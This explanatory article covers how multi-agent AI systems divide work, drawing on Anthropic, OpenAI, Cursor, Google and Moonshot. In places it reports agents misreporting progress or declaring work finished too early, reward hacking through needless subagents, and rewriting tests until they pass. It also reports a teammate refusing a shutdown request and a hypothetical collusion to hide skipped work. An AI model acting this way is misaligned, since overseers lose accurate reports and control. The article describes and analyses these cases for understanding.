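# Orchestrators and subagents: how today's populations of AI agents are organised

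## What are orchestrators and subagents, and in what sense are they a population?

An orchestrator is a running AI model that splits a task into parts, hands them to other running models, called subagents, and combines their results. Companies now build this arrangement into ordinary products for research and programming. OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes a primary agent that delegates to subagents working in parallel, and ChatGPT's "ultra" setting works the same way. Such a group resembles a staff of employees, one agent with many hands and, in some respects, a small society. These comparisons lead to different expectations, and one has to know how the systems work to choose between them.

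### From a model to an agent

Every such system is built on a large language model, a program that reads text and produces more text. Training sets the model's weights, the many billions of numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. After training, the weights are a file that a company can load onto as many machines as it can pay for. Each running session of the model is called an instance. Instances that run on the same weights are copies, though they may be running quite different tasks.

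An instance reads and writes in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one, and companies bill by the token. It can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window holds the instance's instructions, the conversation so far and whatever else it has read. Two copies with identical weights therefore have different information about the job if their windows hold different text.

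By itself, a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when software carries out actions requested in that text. The instance writes a request to use a tool, such as a search engine or a file editor. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the context window, which the instance reads before writing its next request. This repeats until the instance judges the task finished. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) includes delegation in its definition, under which an agent may create files, act on the web or pass tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight.

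The harness is the software around the model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists the control loop, tools, memory, error recovery and subagent management among its parts. The harness is ordinary code, but it can greatly affect performance. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, and 38.3% once the harness retained the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. A harness that can run one loop can also run twenty. Mechanically, a group of agents is just several loops, each with its own context window, and some way to pass text between them.

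### Orchestrator, subagent and handoff

Suppose a dental clinic asks an AI system which of three booking programs to buy. One instance takes the request and acts as orchestrator. It writes an instruction for each program, and the harness starts three subagents. Each subagent reads a price list, some help pages and thirty or forty reviews, then writes half a page on cost, features and complaints. The orchestrator reads these three reports, but not the hundred or so web pages behind them, and writes a recommendation. Each instruction or report that passes between orchestrator and subagent is called a handoff. The number of subagents that one orchestrator directs is its fan-out, which here is three.

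The result depends heavily on what the orchestrator and its subagents pass to each other. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context window that contains its instructions and some project files, but none of the user's conversation. If the clinic mentioned at the start that it needs reminders in Welsh, and the orchestrator leaves this out of the instructions, no subagent will look for it. Subagents can also leave out details when they report back. If one quotes prices with tax and another without, the orchestrator cannot notice the difference unless their reports include that detail.

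Designers accept the loss partly for speed, since three searches can run at once, and partly to protect the orchestrator's context window. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide for users of its programming agent Codex, warns of "context rot", in which a model performs worse as a conversation fills up with less relevant detail. It recommends that subagents handle the test logs and exploration notes and send back summaries. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, argues that subagents are valuable mainly because they keep material out of the orchestrator's context, and that speed matters less. Garg bases this argument on a single incident and calls it exploratory.

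A more formal description comes from Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*. They write any agent as a set of four things,

Φ = (I, C, T, M),

where I is the instruction, C the context, T the tools and M the model. Their orchestrator has only two moves. Delegate(Φ) starts a subagent with a chosen instruction, context, tool set and model, and brings back a short summary, any files the subagent made and any error messages. Finish(y) ends the run with the answer y. This orchestrator never searches or edits anything itself. Other designs are looser, and the lead instance in Claude Code does plenty of the work directly.

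Without an orchestrator, the clinic's three agents would be a flat team, a group with equal roles. They would have to decide among themselves who takes which program and who writes the recommendation. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature, off by default, that falls between a flat team and an orchestrated one. A lead session starts the "teammates" and draws up a shared task list, but the teammates claim tasks from the list and message one another directly.

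### Why these groups count as a population

The groups contain many instances acting at the same time, and their numbers can rise and fall within minutes. Claude Code allows 20 subagents to run at once by default. Subagents can start their own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation, and Anthropic sets no limit on the total over a session. A user can stop a subagent halfway through its work and resume it later with its full history.

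Agents can also be copied, which members of a human group cannot. Claude Code can "fork" a conversation. The new instance inherits everything so far, including the instructions, tools and model, and continues from there. Bengre and Curme (2026), in *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness*, describe the same feature in the software of their company, LangChain. They justify it as a way to avoid waste, because a fresh subagent may reread files that its supervisor has already read. The parent and the fork have the same history up to the split, then diverge as their context windows fill with different text.

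This makes it hard to say how many members a population has. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, imagines an agent that spawns seventeen instances of itself and asks whether they are one agent or seventeen. One could count model types, instances, or groups with the same goal. It also matters whether the copying carried over only the weights, the weights and their standing instructions, or the entire conversation. Instances are the easiest unit because harnesses already count them; the limit of 20 in Claude Code, for example, applies to instances. Counting this way leaves open whether all twenty are a single agent.

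The agents in such a population sometimes all run on the same model and sometimes run on different ones. In Claude Code and Codex, a subagent that a user sets up runs on the same model as the agent that started it, unless someone chooses another. People often do, and the companies encourage it. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 for demanding work and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna for quick scans and routine subtasks. Anthropic's research system used Claude Opus 4 to direct Claude Sonnet 4 subagents. In Claude Code, when an ordinary subscriber's main conversation runs on the Fable model, the built-in search subagent runs on Opus.

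Price explains much of why these systems mix models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Luna scored 84.04% for $1.33 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, while the older GPT-5.5 scored 84.36% for $33.27. Even when the models match, the subagents usually differ in the other three terms of Ruan and colleagues' formula, and only a fork starts as an exact duplicate.

### Three models of the population

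The choice between the single-agent and polity models affects whether we expect a very large population to stay loyal to the people who run it, how well we expect it to coordinate, and where we expect it to be weak. For example, the argument that AI could win by sheer numbers depends on millions of instances cooperating, which is easy under the single-agent model but difficult under the polity model.

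The workforce model treats the population as employees who do assigned work towards goals set by an employer. Members fall short as employees do, by skimping or by aiming for the measure instead of the goal. One version of this is what AI researchers call reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score by cheating the grader instead of doing the task. Ruan and colleagues describe a family of similar designs, in which each subagent has a fixed role and set of skills. The model predicts that members will be loyal as long as they are well instructed and supervised, and that they will coordinate about as well as they are managed. Such a population has the same weaknesses as a firm, such as vague briefs, duplicated effort and a bottleneck at the top. Extra workers help until directing them takes more work than they contribute.

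On the single-agent model, one agent acts through many instances. In the modest form, the orchestrator is the agent and the subagents are extra working memory for it. Garg's argument suggests this form, as do the designs that, in Ruan and colleagues' account, use subagents only as isolated threads of context. The strong form holds that copies share aims and habits so closely that they would pursue a common goal with no orchestrator and perhaps no messages between them. Coordination would then take little effort, since each instance could work out what the others will do by asking what it would do in their place. Either all the instances would be loyal or none would, which is reassuring only if the common goal is a good one. The main weakness would be uniformity, because a trick that fools one instance would fool the rest.

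In the polity model, members have partly separate aims, so they need rules to act together. Two instances may have different aims simply because they have different instructions, or because each is scored on its own part of the task. If this model is right, we should expect bargaining, local customs, factions, and members who benefit from others' work without contributing. Coordination could collapse where the rules are missing or members stop following them. Members might be loyal to a subgroup instead of the operator. An attacker would target the rules, for example by forging the messages that members trust.

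### Six tests

An observer with access to a system's logs could look for the following.

| Test | Favours the workforce model | Favours the single-agent model | Favours the polity model |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Where goals come from | The operator's instructions supply them | Instances pursue the same goal without instructions to do so | Members or subgroups form goals of their own |
| Whether interests conflict | Members skimp on effort but do not work against one another | No instance gains at another's expense | Members compete for credit, resources or survival |
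| Who has authority | A superior, by position | No one needs it, since any instance would decide alike | Whoever the members' rules or consent put in charge |
| What information members share | What the job requires, through handoffs | Everything relevant, or so little that only likeness explains their agreement | What suits them; some members withhold or trade it |
| How the group settles disputes | A superior decides | Disputes end once all instances have the same facts | Members vote, bargain or appeal to a rule |
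| Whether failures are independent | Partly; workers differ, but one bad instruction misleads many | No; instances fail together | Partly; failures follow the lines between subgroups |

Goals and interests are the hardest to observe. Anyone with the weights can inspect them, but *How to Count AIs* points out that almost nobody can tell what they mean, so the evidence has to come from behaviour. A designer's stated objective does not settle it either. Ruan and colleagues set out to maximise

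E[1{Success(G)} − λ · Cost(τ)],

where G is the user's goal, τ the record of the run and λ the weight on cost. The first term is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E takes the average over runs. Nothing in the formula stands for an interest of the subagents. That tells us what the designers want from the group, while the polity model is a claim about what the members in fact do.

Poor teamwork is also easy to mistake for conflict. Bengio and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, where agents share a goal but fail to align their behaviour, from collusion, which is secret cooperation, typically at someone else's expense. If two of the clinic's subagents research the same program by mistake, they have miscoordinated, which is consistent with any of the three models. It would be collusion if they agreed to hide from the orchestrator that neither had read the reviews, and that is harder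 to explain with the workforce model.

The test of authority is who wins when two parties disagree. A Claude Code subagent takes direction from the agent that launched it, but a message from an agent never counts as the user's approval and cannot change a subagent's permissions, much as a manager may assign work but not sign for the firm's owner. In the experimental team feature, a teammate can refuse the lead's request to shut down and explain why, which looks more like membership, though the user can still stop that teammate with a keystroke.

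Subagents within one product can have different amounts of information, and so fit different models. A fresh subagent that knows only its brief resembles a contractor, whereas a fork that remembers the whole conversation best fits the single-agent model, at least in its first few minutes.

The independence of subagents' failures can be measured. Suppose three subagents review a program and each misses a certain kind of bug one time in ten. If their misses are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If they share a blind spot completely, all three miss it one time in ten, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. A correlated error is a mistake that many instances make together because they share weights, training or instructions. A group that mixes models should fall somewhere between these two rates, though perhaps closer to one in ten than its designers hope if the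 models come from one company and were trained on much the same data.

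## How does a lead model hand out work and gather the results?

Anthropic's Research feature, added to Claude in 2025, is a good example of the basic procedure because the company described both the finished design and the mistakes in early versions.

### A question's path through Claude Research

When a user asks a question, the lead agent first plans an approach and saves the plan to a memory outside its context window. The window holds 200,000 tokens, and the harness cuts text off once a job exceeds that limit, so without a saved copy the lead agent could lose its plan.

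The lead agent then starts subagents, usually three to five at a time, and gives each a separate part of the question. Each subagent searches, reads the results, reasons in writing about their quality and what is still missing, and uses that reasoning to choose its next query. It can use three or more tools at once. Early versions searched one step at a time, and running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

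Each subagent returns a condensed report. The lead agent combines the reports and decides whether they answer the question. If they don't, it changes its strategy or starts more subagents, and the cycle repeats. When it has enough information, it passes the findings to a separate citation agent, which searches the documents for the passage that supports each claim. The user then receives the report with its citations.

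The citation pass is useful because the lead agent writes about pages that mostly only its subagents have read. It shows where a claim came from, but it doesn't prevent agents from using bad sources. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms, sites written to rank highly in search engines, over academic papers and personal blogs that ranked lower. Because the agents shared this tendency, using more of them would just have returned more content farms. Adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped.

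Anthropic's example of a task that suits the system is naming every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. This takes dozens of independent look-ups. A single agent searched slowly, one look-up at a time, and failed to find the answer. The multi-agent system divided the companies among subagents and answered correctly. The task also suits condensed reports, since the lead agent needs only the names, not the web pages they came from.

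Few questions are this easy to divide among subagents. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that most programming tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research tasks do, and that the design works poorly when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another's work.

### What a good instruction contains

Much of the result depends on a few paragraphs that the lead agent writes before any searching begins. Anthropic's engineers concluded that a subagent needs an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. At first they let the lead agent write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent took this to mean the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Each had followed its instruction, but none could see what the others were doing,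 so only the instructions could divide the work between them.

In a better instruction, the lead model might ask one subagent to explain why carmakers ran short of chips in 2021, to prefer company filings and trade statistics to news reports, and to return a dated list of causes with a source for each. It might also tell the subagent not to research current supply chains because another subagent is covering them. This is easy to forget, but the first subagent has no other way to learn that the second exists.

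The workforce model predicts vague briefs and duplicated effort. But human researchers in one office would probably have found out within a few hours that two of them were doing the same job.

The lead agent also has to decide how much work a question needs, and early versions were bad at this. Some started 50 subagents for a simple query. Others searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and some agents distracted one another with constant updates. Anthropic responded by adding rules of thumb to the prompts.

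| Kind of question | Number of agents | Tool calls |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 subagents | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents, with clearly divided responsibilities | No set number |

Under these rules, a comparison takes 20 to 60 tool calls, while a simple fact takes at most ten. The lead agent still has to recognise which kind of question it has, and some questions that look like simple facts turn out to need extensive research.

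The engineers developed the rules by watching agents fail. They ran the system's exact prompts and tools in simulation, followed the agents step by step, and tested changes on about 20 realistic queries. A sample this small is enough when a change of wording might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%, which Anthropic says is common early in development. A model graded the answers for accuracy, citations, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. However, a model that favors the same sources as the agents is a poor judge of source quality, and it was people who noticed that the agents were using content farms.

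Tool descriptions matter as much as subagent instructions, because an agent chooses a tool by reading its description. Anthropic built an agent that tries a faulty tool dozens of times and then rewrites the tool's description. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. But small changes to the lead agent can alter the subagents' behaviour unpredictably, so a fix for one kind of question needs testing on the others.

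### What the extra agents buy and what they cost

On Anthropic's own test of research questions, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This figure is relative, so if the single agent had scored 40 out of 100, the team would have scored about 76.

Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to using more tokens. In its analysis of results on BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the figure to 95%. Persistence helps on BrowseComp because the answers are hard to find but fairly easy to recognise. Token use probably matters less in work that depends on one good idea. Even on searches, upgrading to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the tokens available to Claude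 Sonnet 3.7 did.

In Anthropic's data, an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. A team therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as an agent working alone. The 90.2% gain reflects both the division of work and this larger budget, and only comparisons at equal token budgets can separate the two effects. The customer pays for all the tokens, which may be worthwhile for an investment firm that needs a full list of directors, but not for someone looking up a train time.

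Teams can lose time as well as money. The lead agent in Claude Research starts a batch of subagents and waits for all of them before it does anything else. The time for the whole job is roughly

T = Σᵣ (Lᵣ + maxᵢ Sᵣ,ᵢ),

where Lᵣ is the time the lead agent itself takes in round r, and Sᵣ,ᵢ is the time that subagent i takes in that round. The slowest subagent sets the pace. If four subagents finish in three minutes and the fifth spends twenty on a slow archive, the lead agent waits twenty minutes with four reports already in hand. Bigger teams make such delays more likely. Suppose each subagent has one chance in twenty of getting stuck. A team of three then has a 14% chance of at least one delay, and a team of ten has a 40% chance.

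The lead agent cannot redirect its subagents while it waits, either. The subagents cannot message each other, so if one discovers in its first minute that the question rests on a false assumption, the others carry on. Anthropic accepted these limits because waiting keeps coordination simple. If subagents could report and start new work at any moment, the lead agent would have to combine results that arrive in any order, keep all the agents' information consistent and stop one agent's error from spreading to the rest. The company expected this added complexity to become worthwhile as models took on longer tasks.

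### Deeper hierarchies and open channels

By late 2026 several products had loosened these restrictions. Claude Code now has three layers of subagents, and the coding company Cursor separates planners, which divide the work, from workers, which carry it out. With more layers, a subagent that finds its task too big can split it without going back to the lead agent. But each layer also adds a handoff where details can be lost. The dental clinic's need for reminders in Welsh would be rewritten three times on the way down, and anything a subagent at the bottom found out about it would be summarised three times on the way back.

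Coding tools have also begun to let separate conversations exchange messages. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's Codex app began letting one thread, a continuing conversation with its own agent, open new threads and write to others. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes running a small Mac software company this way. Each project had an orchestrator that was not allowed to build anything itself. It opened a thread for each piece of work, collected questions from the threads and brought them to Groth, who no longer had to check a dozen conversations.

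Groth later moved the arrangement to Claude Code and now has a top orchestrator that manages the others. It sends new work to the right project, follows up on stalled work and writes a digest every morning. At the bottom, each thread is responsible for one result, such as a bug fix, and works on its own copy of the code. A fresh agent reviews the result before it goes into the main version. Anthropic's Projects feature for Claude Code works similarly in the cloud, with one thread coordinating others that run in parallel. Unlike a subagent in Claude Research, a thread can receive messages while it works, so an orchestrator can correct it partway through.

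Groth's main product received 363 commits (recorded changes to its code) between January and early September, and 2,028 in two weeks from the end of September. These numbers measure activity, and Groth used to work for a day or more before recording a change, which makes the earlier figure look low. With orchestrators in Codex, the product received 65 to 92 commits a week. It received 225 in the week Groth moved to Claude Code and its new Opus 5.5 model, and 1,516 the week after. Groth says the setup was the same and the model made the difference.

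Over those two weeks Groth, the company's only staff member, merged 478 batches of changes into that one product, about 34 a day. Hardly anyone could read that much code closely while also running a business. The user in this system still decides on priorities, taste and money, but much of the authority to approve work must in practice have passed to the reviewing agents.

In all of these designs, the agents communicate mostly up and down the hierarchy. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, the documentation for a preview command in its coding environment Antigravity, describes named agents that split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board, while a verifier checks their work. With such a board, the three semiconductor subagents could have seen one another's plans and divided the subject themselves.

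A board has drawbacks, though. Every post that an agent reads takes up room in its context window, and agents in early versions of Claude Research distracted one another with updates. A false post can also mislead the whole team directly, whereas an orchestrator can catch a subagent's false report before passing it on. A verifier is therefore more important in a swarm than in a system of isolated subagents.

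Google's related command, /teamwork, relies even more on checking. Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork* announced it to outside users on November 13, 2026, with results in mathematics, chemistry, systems software and machine learning produced with help from human experts. Several agents try solutions in parallel, and automatic checkers that Google calls falsifiers determine which ones work (Cornelißen, 2026, in *Antigravity*). A falsifier can be a set of software tests, a simulator, a proof checker or a hardware counter that measures speed. Each agent gets only the files and tools its part requires, which should keep it from losing track of what it is doing on tasks that last several days.

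For large code migrations, /teamwork starts on a module only once the modules it depends on compile, and it checks the result against the original, unaltered tests. This is meant to stop agents from substituting a dummy for a missing part or rewriting a test until it passes. The lead agent doesn't have to rely on a subagent's own report for anything that a falsifier can check. But a test suite can't check the answer to a question such as why carmakers ran short of chips.

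Some companies have removed subagents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that in several corporate deployments, a single agent with "skills", packages of instructions that it loads when needed, frequently produced better work than a design with subagents, often faster and at lower cost. One company had about a dozen specialist subagents behind its customer service and found it hard to keep their tone consistent. Anthropic says companies too often copy their organisation chart by giving each department its own subagent. Its advice to use fewer agents deserves some trust, because Anthropic earns its money from the tokens that agents use.

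It still recommends subagents when a single agent's performance measurably drops as its context window fills, or when tasks can run in parallel in fresh windows that the system then discards. Subagents can also help when one agent has trouble choosing among its tools or has conflicting instructions. The search for board members easily meets the second condition, since its tasks can run in parallel. A conversation in which a customer wants to change an order and then asks about the refund meets none of the conditions.

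### Training an orchestrator to delegate

Anthropic improved delegation in Claude Research mainly by rewriting prompts. Prompts are quick to change and anyone can read them, but a person has to think of each rule, and a rule like "two to four subagents for a comparison" will be wrong for many comparisons. The alternative is to train the model to delegate. It can then learn finer rules than a person would write, provided that the developers can score the results.

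The simplest training method is imitation. Ruan and colleagues took records of expert orchestration and adjusted their orchestrator's weights to make the expert's choices as probable as possible:

θ* = arg maxθ Σₜ log pθ(aₜ* | sₜ),

where θ stands for the weights, sₜ for the state of the job at step t, and aₜ* for what the expert did next, either delegating a particular subtask or finishing. The training improved first-attempt success by 11.51% on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps of reasoning and the use of tools. They also tried a method halfway between prompting and training, in which a second model reads the records of past runs, with their scores and costs, and proposes edits to the orchestrator's prompt. This improved success on GAIA by 3.03% and cut the average cost by 18.5%.

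Training a model by imitation requires examples, and hardly anyone has records of experts directing a hundred subagents. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the ones that led to high scores more likely. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) calls this the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. By Moonshot's figures, Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents over 1,500 coordinated steps, and its successor K2.6 can direct up to 300 over 4,000. As of May 2026, public material on Codex and Claude Code did not disclose whether OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to coordinate.

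Moonshot's technical report on K2.5 describes training the orchestrator while keeping the subagents' weights frozen. If both had been learning at once, it would have been unclear whether a run failed because the orchestrator divided the task badly or because a subagent searched badly. Since the subagents' ability stayed the same, the orchestrator could also learn what to expect from them.

An orchestrator trained only on the success of its final answers may learn never to delegate. Suppose it solves 40% of tasks alone. At first its instructions to subagents are poor, so it solves only 25% when it delegates. Training favours whatever scores better at the moment, so the orchestrator delegates less and less. Without practice, it never learns to delegate well, which would have let it solve 60%. Moonshot calls this "serial collapse", and countered it with a bonus for starting subagents.

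The bonus allows reward hacking, since an orchestrator can collect it by starting subagents that have nothing useful to do. Moonshot therefore added a reward for subtasks that the subagents complete. It reduced both extra rewards to zero over the course of training, so in the end only the result of the whole task counted. It also measured the length of a run by the slowest subagent in each round, much like the formula for waiting time above, so splitting a task saved steps only if it shortened the longest part.

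An orchestrator that can choose among several subagents may also come to favour one for no good reason. Suppose two are equally able, but one happens to succeed at its first few tasks. Training makes the orchestrator pick that one more often, so the other is rarely tried. If the subagents are learning too, the favourite gets most of the practice and becomes better. Freezing the subagents prevents this gap in ability from developing, but the orchestrator may still settle on a favourite too early. Developers can make it try the others now and then, though this makes some runs worse.

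Both failures are hard to correct because a final score gives so little information about the decisions that led to it. Zhang points out that when all members of a team receive the same reward, it becomes a weaker signal of what each one contributed. The decision to start subagents is also hard to judge, because the record of a run with six subagents does not show how the run would have gone with two. Finding out requires running the task again.

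Zhang divides the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to start a subagent, which one to use, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Researchers can now study some of these decisions cheaply. *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (kashif, mhassanch and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on training agents to communicate, gives an example that runs in about five hours and costs roughly $50. But none of the 84 works that Zhang's survey covered up to May 4, 2026 explicitly used reinforcement learning to train the decision to stop. Early versions of Claude Research didn't stop when they should have and kept searching for sources that did not exist.

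## What happens when hundreds of agents share one project?

Agents that write code for the same program can break one another's work. If one agent renames a function, any code that other agents wrote to use it stops working. Three subagents that research booking programs don't have this problem, because each reads web pages and writes its own report. Cursor has published the most detailed record of how a group of coding agents behaves as it grows, in posts from January to November 2026 that cover groups of twenty to about 2,000 agents. Almost all the figures are Cursor's own, and Cursor now sells the system, but the posts are still useful, partly because they describe so many failures.

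### Twenty agents and a lock

The work began as a side project of Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, who wanted to see how far one agent could get in building a web browser from scratch. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan and then repeatedly telling it to keep going. The agent wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the plan, got stuck on details and kept claiming success when it was far from finished. Lin then had the agent divide the plan into tasks and manually started a separate agent for each one. This produced more code, but the results were not much better because the agents could not communicate.

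*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes Cursor's next attempt, a flat team of agents with equal roles. The agents coordinated through a shared file, where each one checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and recorded its progress. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, Cursor put a lock on the file so that only one agent could change it at a time. Some agents held the lock for too long, didn't release it or failed while holding it, and others changed the file without taking the lock at all. Even when locking worked, most agents spent their time waiting, and twenty of them got only as much done as two or three.

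Cursor then replaced the lock with a simpler check. Any agent could read the file at any time, but its change would fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was sturdier, but the agents still avoided hard tasks in favour of small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for making the whole browser work. Lin attributes this to the lack of hierarchy, which is plausible. An agent can finish a small fix alone, but if it rebuilds the page layout, its changes will conflict with those of many other agents, and nothing in its instructions makes the layout its job. Agents could behave this way without having any aims of their own.

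### Planners, workers and a judge

Cursor next gave the agents different roles. A planner set out the work, and an "executor" handed tasks to workers and was responsible for completing the plan. When the executor finished, a judge decided whether to run another round. Workers could now concentrate on one task each. But as in Claude Research, every round lasted as long as its slowest worker, and a plan made at the start could not account for what the workers discovered.

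To fix this, Cursor merged the planner and executor into one agent that planned continuously, without waiting for every worker to finish. That agent had to explore the code, plan, start workers, check on them, review and merge their changes, and decide when the job was done. It began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself, start only a few narrow tasks and declare the project complete too early. Lin attributes these problems to the agent having too many roles at once.

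The design Cursor settled on gives each agent less to do. A root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. When part of the goal is large enough to divide, the planner starts a subplanner for it, and the subplanner can do the same. A worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and never communicates with other workers. When it finishes, it sends its planner a single handoff covering what it did and any concerns, surprises or departures from the plan. A planner with nothing left to do still receives these handoffs and can start planning again. Lin's January post describes a judge that ends each cycle, but Cursor had dropped it by the time of the fuller account in February because the agents were following instructions to completion without it.

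Cursor also dropped an "integrator", an agent that checked and merged all the work, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it. It also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. Under that rule, a single typing mistake could halt the whole group, as workers left their own tasks to fix it and interfered with one another's repairs. Once Cursor allowed small errors through, an agent usually fixed each one soon afterwards. Lin says the error rate stayed low and steady, but that a finished product would probably need a separate, cleaned-up version of the code.

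With so many agents, the wording of an instruction mattered even more than it had for Claude Research. A planner told to generate "many tasks" produced only a few, while one told to generate 20 to 100 planned much more ambitiously. An instruction to implement the web's published standards led agents to work at length on features that hardly any website uses.

### How good was the browser?

The agents, running on GPT-5.2, worked for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of Rust code. They didn't ask for human help and couldn't have received any, because Cursor's harness let a person stop a run but not steer it. At the peak, about 2,000 agents were running, with roughly 300 on each machine, according to *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison's (2026) interview with Lin about the browser. Each machine's agents worked on their own part of the browser.

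Two days after Cursor's announcement, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build the browser and failed. The compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, reported 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. Cursor's tolerance of small errors probably explains part of this. If agents fix each error within a few commits but keep introducing new ones elsewhere, the error rate stays steady and the whole program may never compile.

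Cursor soon fixed the build, and by January 19 the programmer Simon Willison had the browser running. His post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), which has the same title as Lin's, reports that pages were legible and mostly correct. Google's home page had a huge plus sign near the search button, and Willison's blog showed one closing quotation mark several times. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, did not work because an agent had switched it off while others were still building support for it.

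Another agent had imported an existing JavaScript engine so that it would not have to wait for them, and planned to remove it later. Agents had also used an existing library to arrange items on the page, which they arguably should not have done for a browser built "from scratch". Lin blames the instructions, which never said what the agents had to write themselves. A list of forbidden libraries corrected the problem in a later run.

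The code was also hard to maintain. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, placing it in the bottom 5% of systems the firm sees. Changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. The architecture scored 2.1 out of 5 because the parts depended too much on one another. The firm sells this kind of analysis, but Cursor's own assessment is similar. In Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026), Cursor engineer Jonas Nelle admits he would not delete Chrome and use this browser instead. Lin says Cursor never intended it as a usable product.

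By the time of that analysis the code had grown to over 3 million lines, which the firm equates to about 110 years of one developer's work, though this measures volume more than achievement. Irritated by the publicity, embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single Codex agent, which produced a basic browser in 20,000 lines with no outside Rust libraries. Willison (2026) tested it and reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it displayed the same blog well, apart from one missing image. Cursor's agents attempted far more of a browser's functions and had no skilled programmer guiding them, but the single agent that did have one came surprisingly close on simple pages.

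### What went wrong at higher speed

Cursor's next large experiment was easier to divide among agents. *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, by Lin, Modi and colleagues, describes a collaboration with the chipmaker NVIDIA on 235 kernels, small programs that do the calculations for AI models on graphics chips. A planner and its workers spent three weeks optimising them. The resulting kernels were on average 38% faster than versions optimised by a single agent, although the group beat that baseline on only 149 of the 235. Each kernel is a separate problem with its own speed test, so workers have little reason to edit one another's code. The planner could move workers to the kernels where the measurements suggested they would help most.

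Unlike the project with 235 separate pieces, most large programs have pieces that depend on one another. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) described Cursor's redesign for such programs. It kept the planners and workers but replaced Git, the standard software for recording and combining changes to code. Git's locks barely affect one developer but hold up hundreds of agents. Cursor says its replacement peaks at about 1,000 commits per second, compared with about 1,000 per hour in the browser project. Every change passes through this software, so Cursor could also use it to detect collisions and enforce some new rules.

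One problem was that planners unaware of each other would design the same thing in different ways. If one planner handles storing dates and another handles searching them, each may invent its own date format, and dozens of workers may build on both formats before anyone notices. Cursor fixed this by changing the planners' prompts. Planners must now make design decisions themselves instead of leaving them to the agents below, and check that no two tasks they delegate involve the same decision. Anthropic's engineers had learned much the same lesson from the duplicated semiconductor searches.

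Planners that did know about each other sometimes kept reversing each other's changes to the same files. Software for merging changes cannot help here, because both versions may be good code based on incompatible decisions. Cursor now has agents record their decisions in shared design documents, and any code that depends on a decision must contain a reference to the document, which the compiler checks. When two documents contradict each other, a "reconciler" merges them, and the result reaches all the affected code through the references. This remedy relies on a shared record of decisions, without bargaining or voting, which suggests that the planners had different information rather than different aims.

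Workers also ran into merge conflicts, which arise when two agents change the same lines of a file, each starting from a version without the other's change, and the software cannot combine the two automatically. To resolve a conflict well, a worker would have to set its own task aside and find out what the other agent was trying to do. Workers were bad at this, and usually either overwrote the other change or abandoned their own. Now a third agent with no stake in either change resolves the conflict. It handles only conflicts, so other work does not have to wait for it as it did for the integrator.

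The expected number of such collisions rises faster than the number of agents. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might clash, which is 190 for twenty agents and 44,850 for three hundred. If each pair is equally likely to clash whatever the size of the group, a group fifteen times as large has about 236 times as many conflicts. A planner can counter this by assigning agents to different parts of the project, so that most pairs never work on the same part.

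In Cursor's projects, many agents each added a few lines to some of the same files, and no agent was responsible for keeping those files short. The files became slow to copy, compare and merge, and agents constantly collided in them. A worker can now flag a bloated file, and the system then blocks new commits to it while an outside agent splits it into smaller ones.

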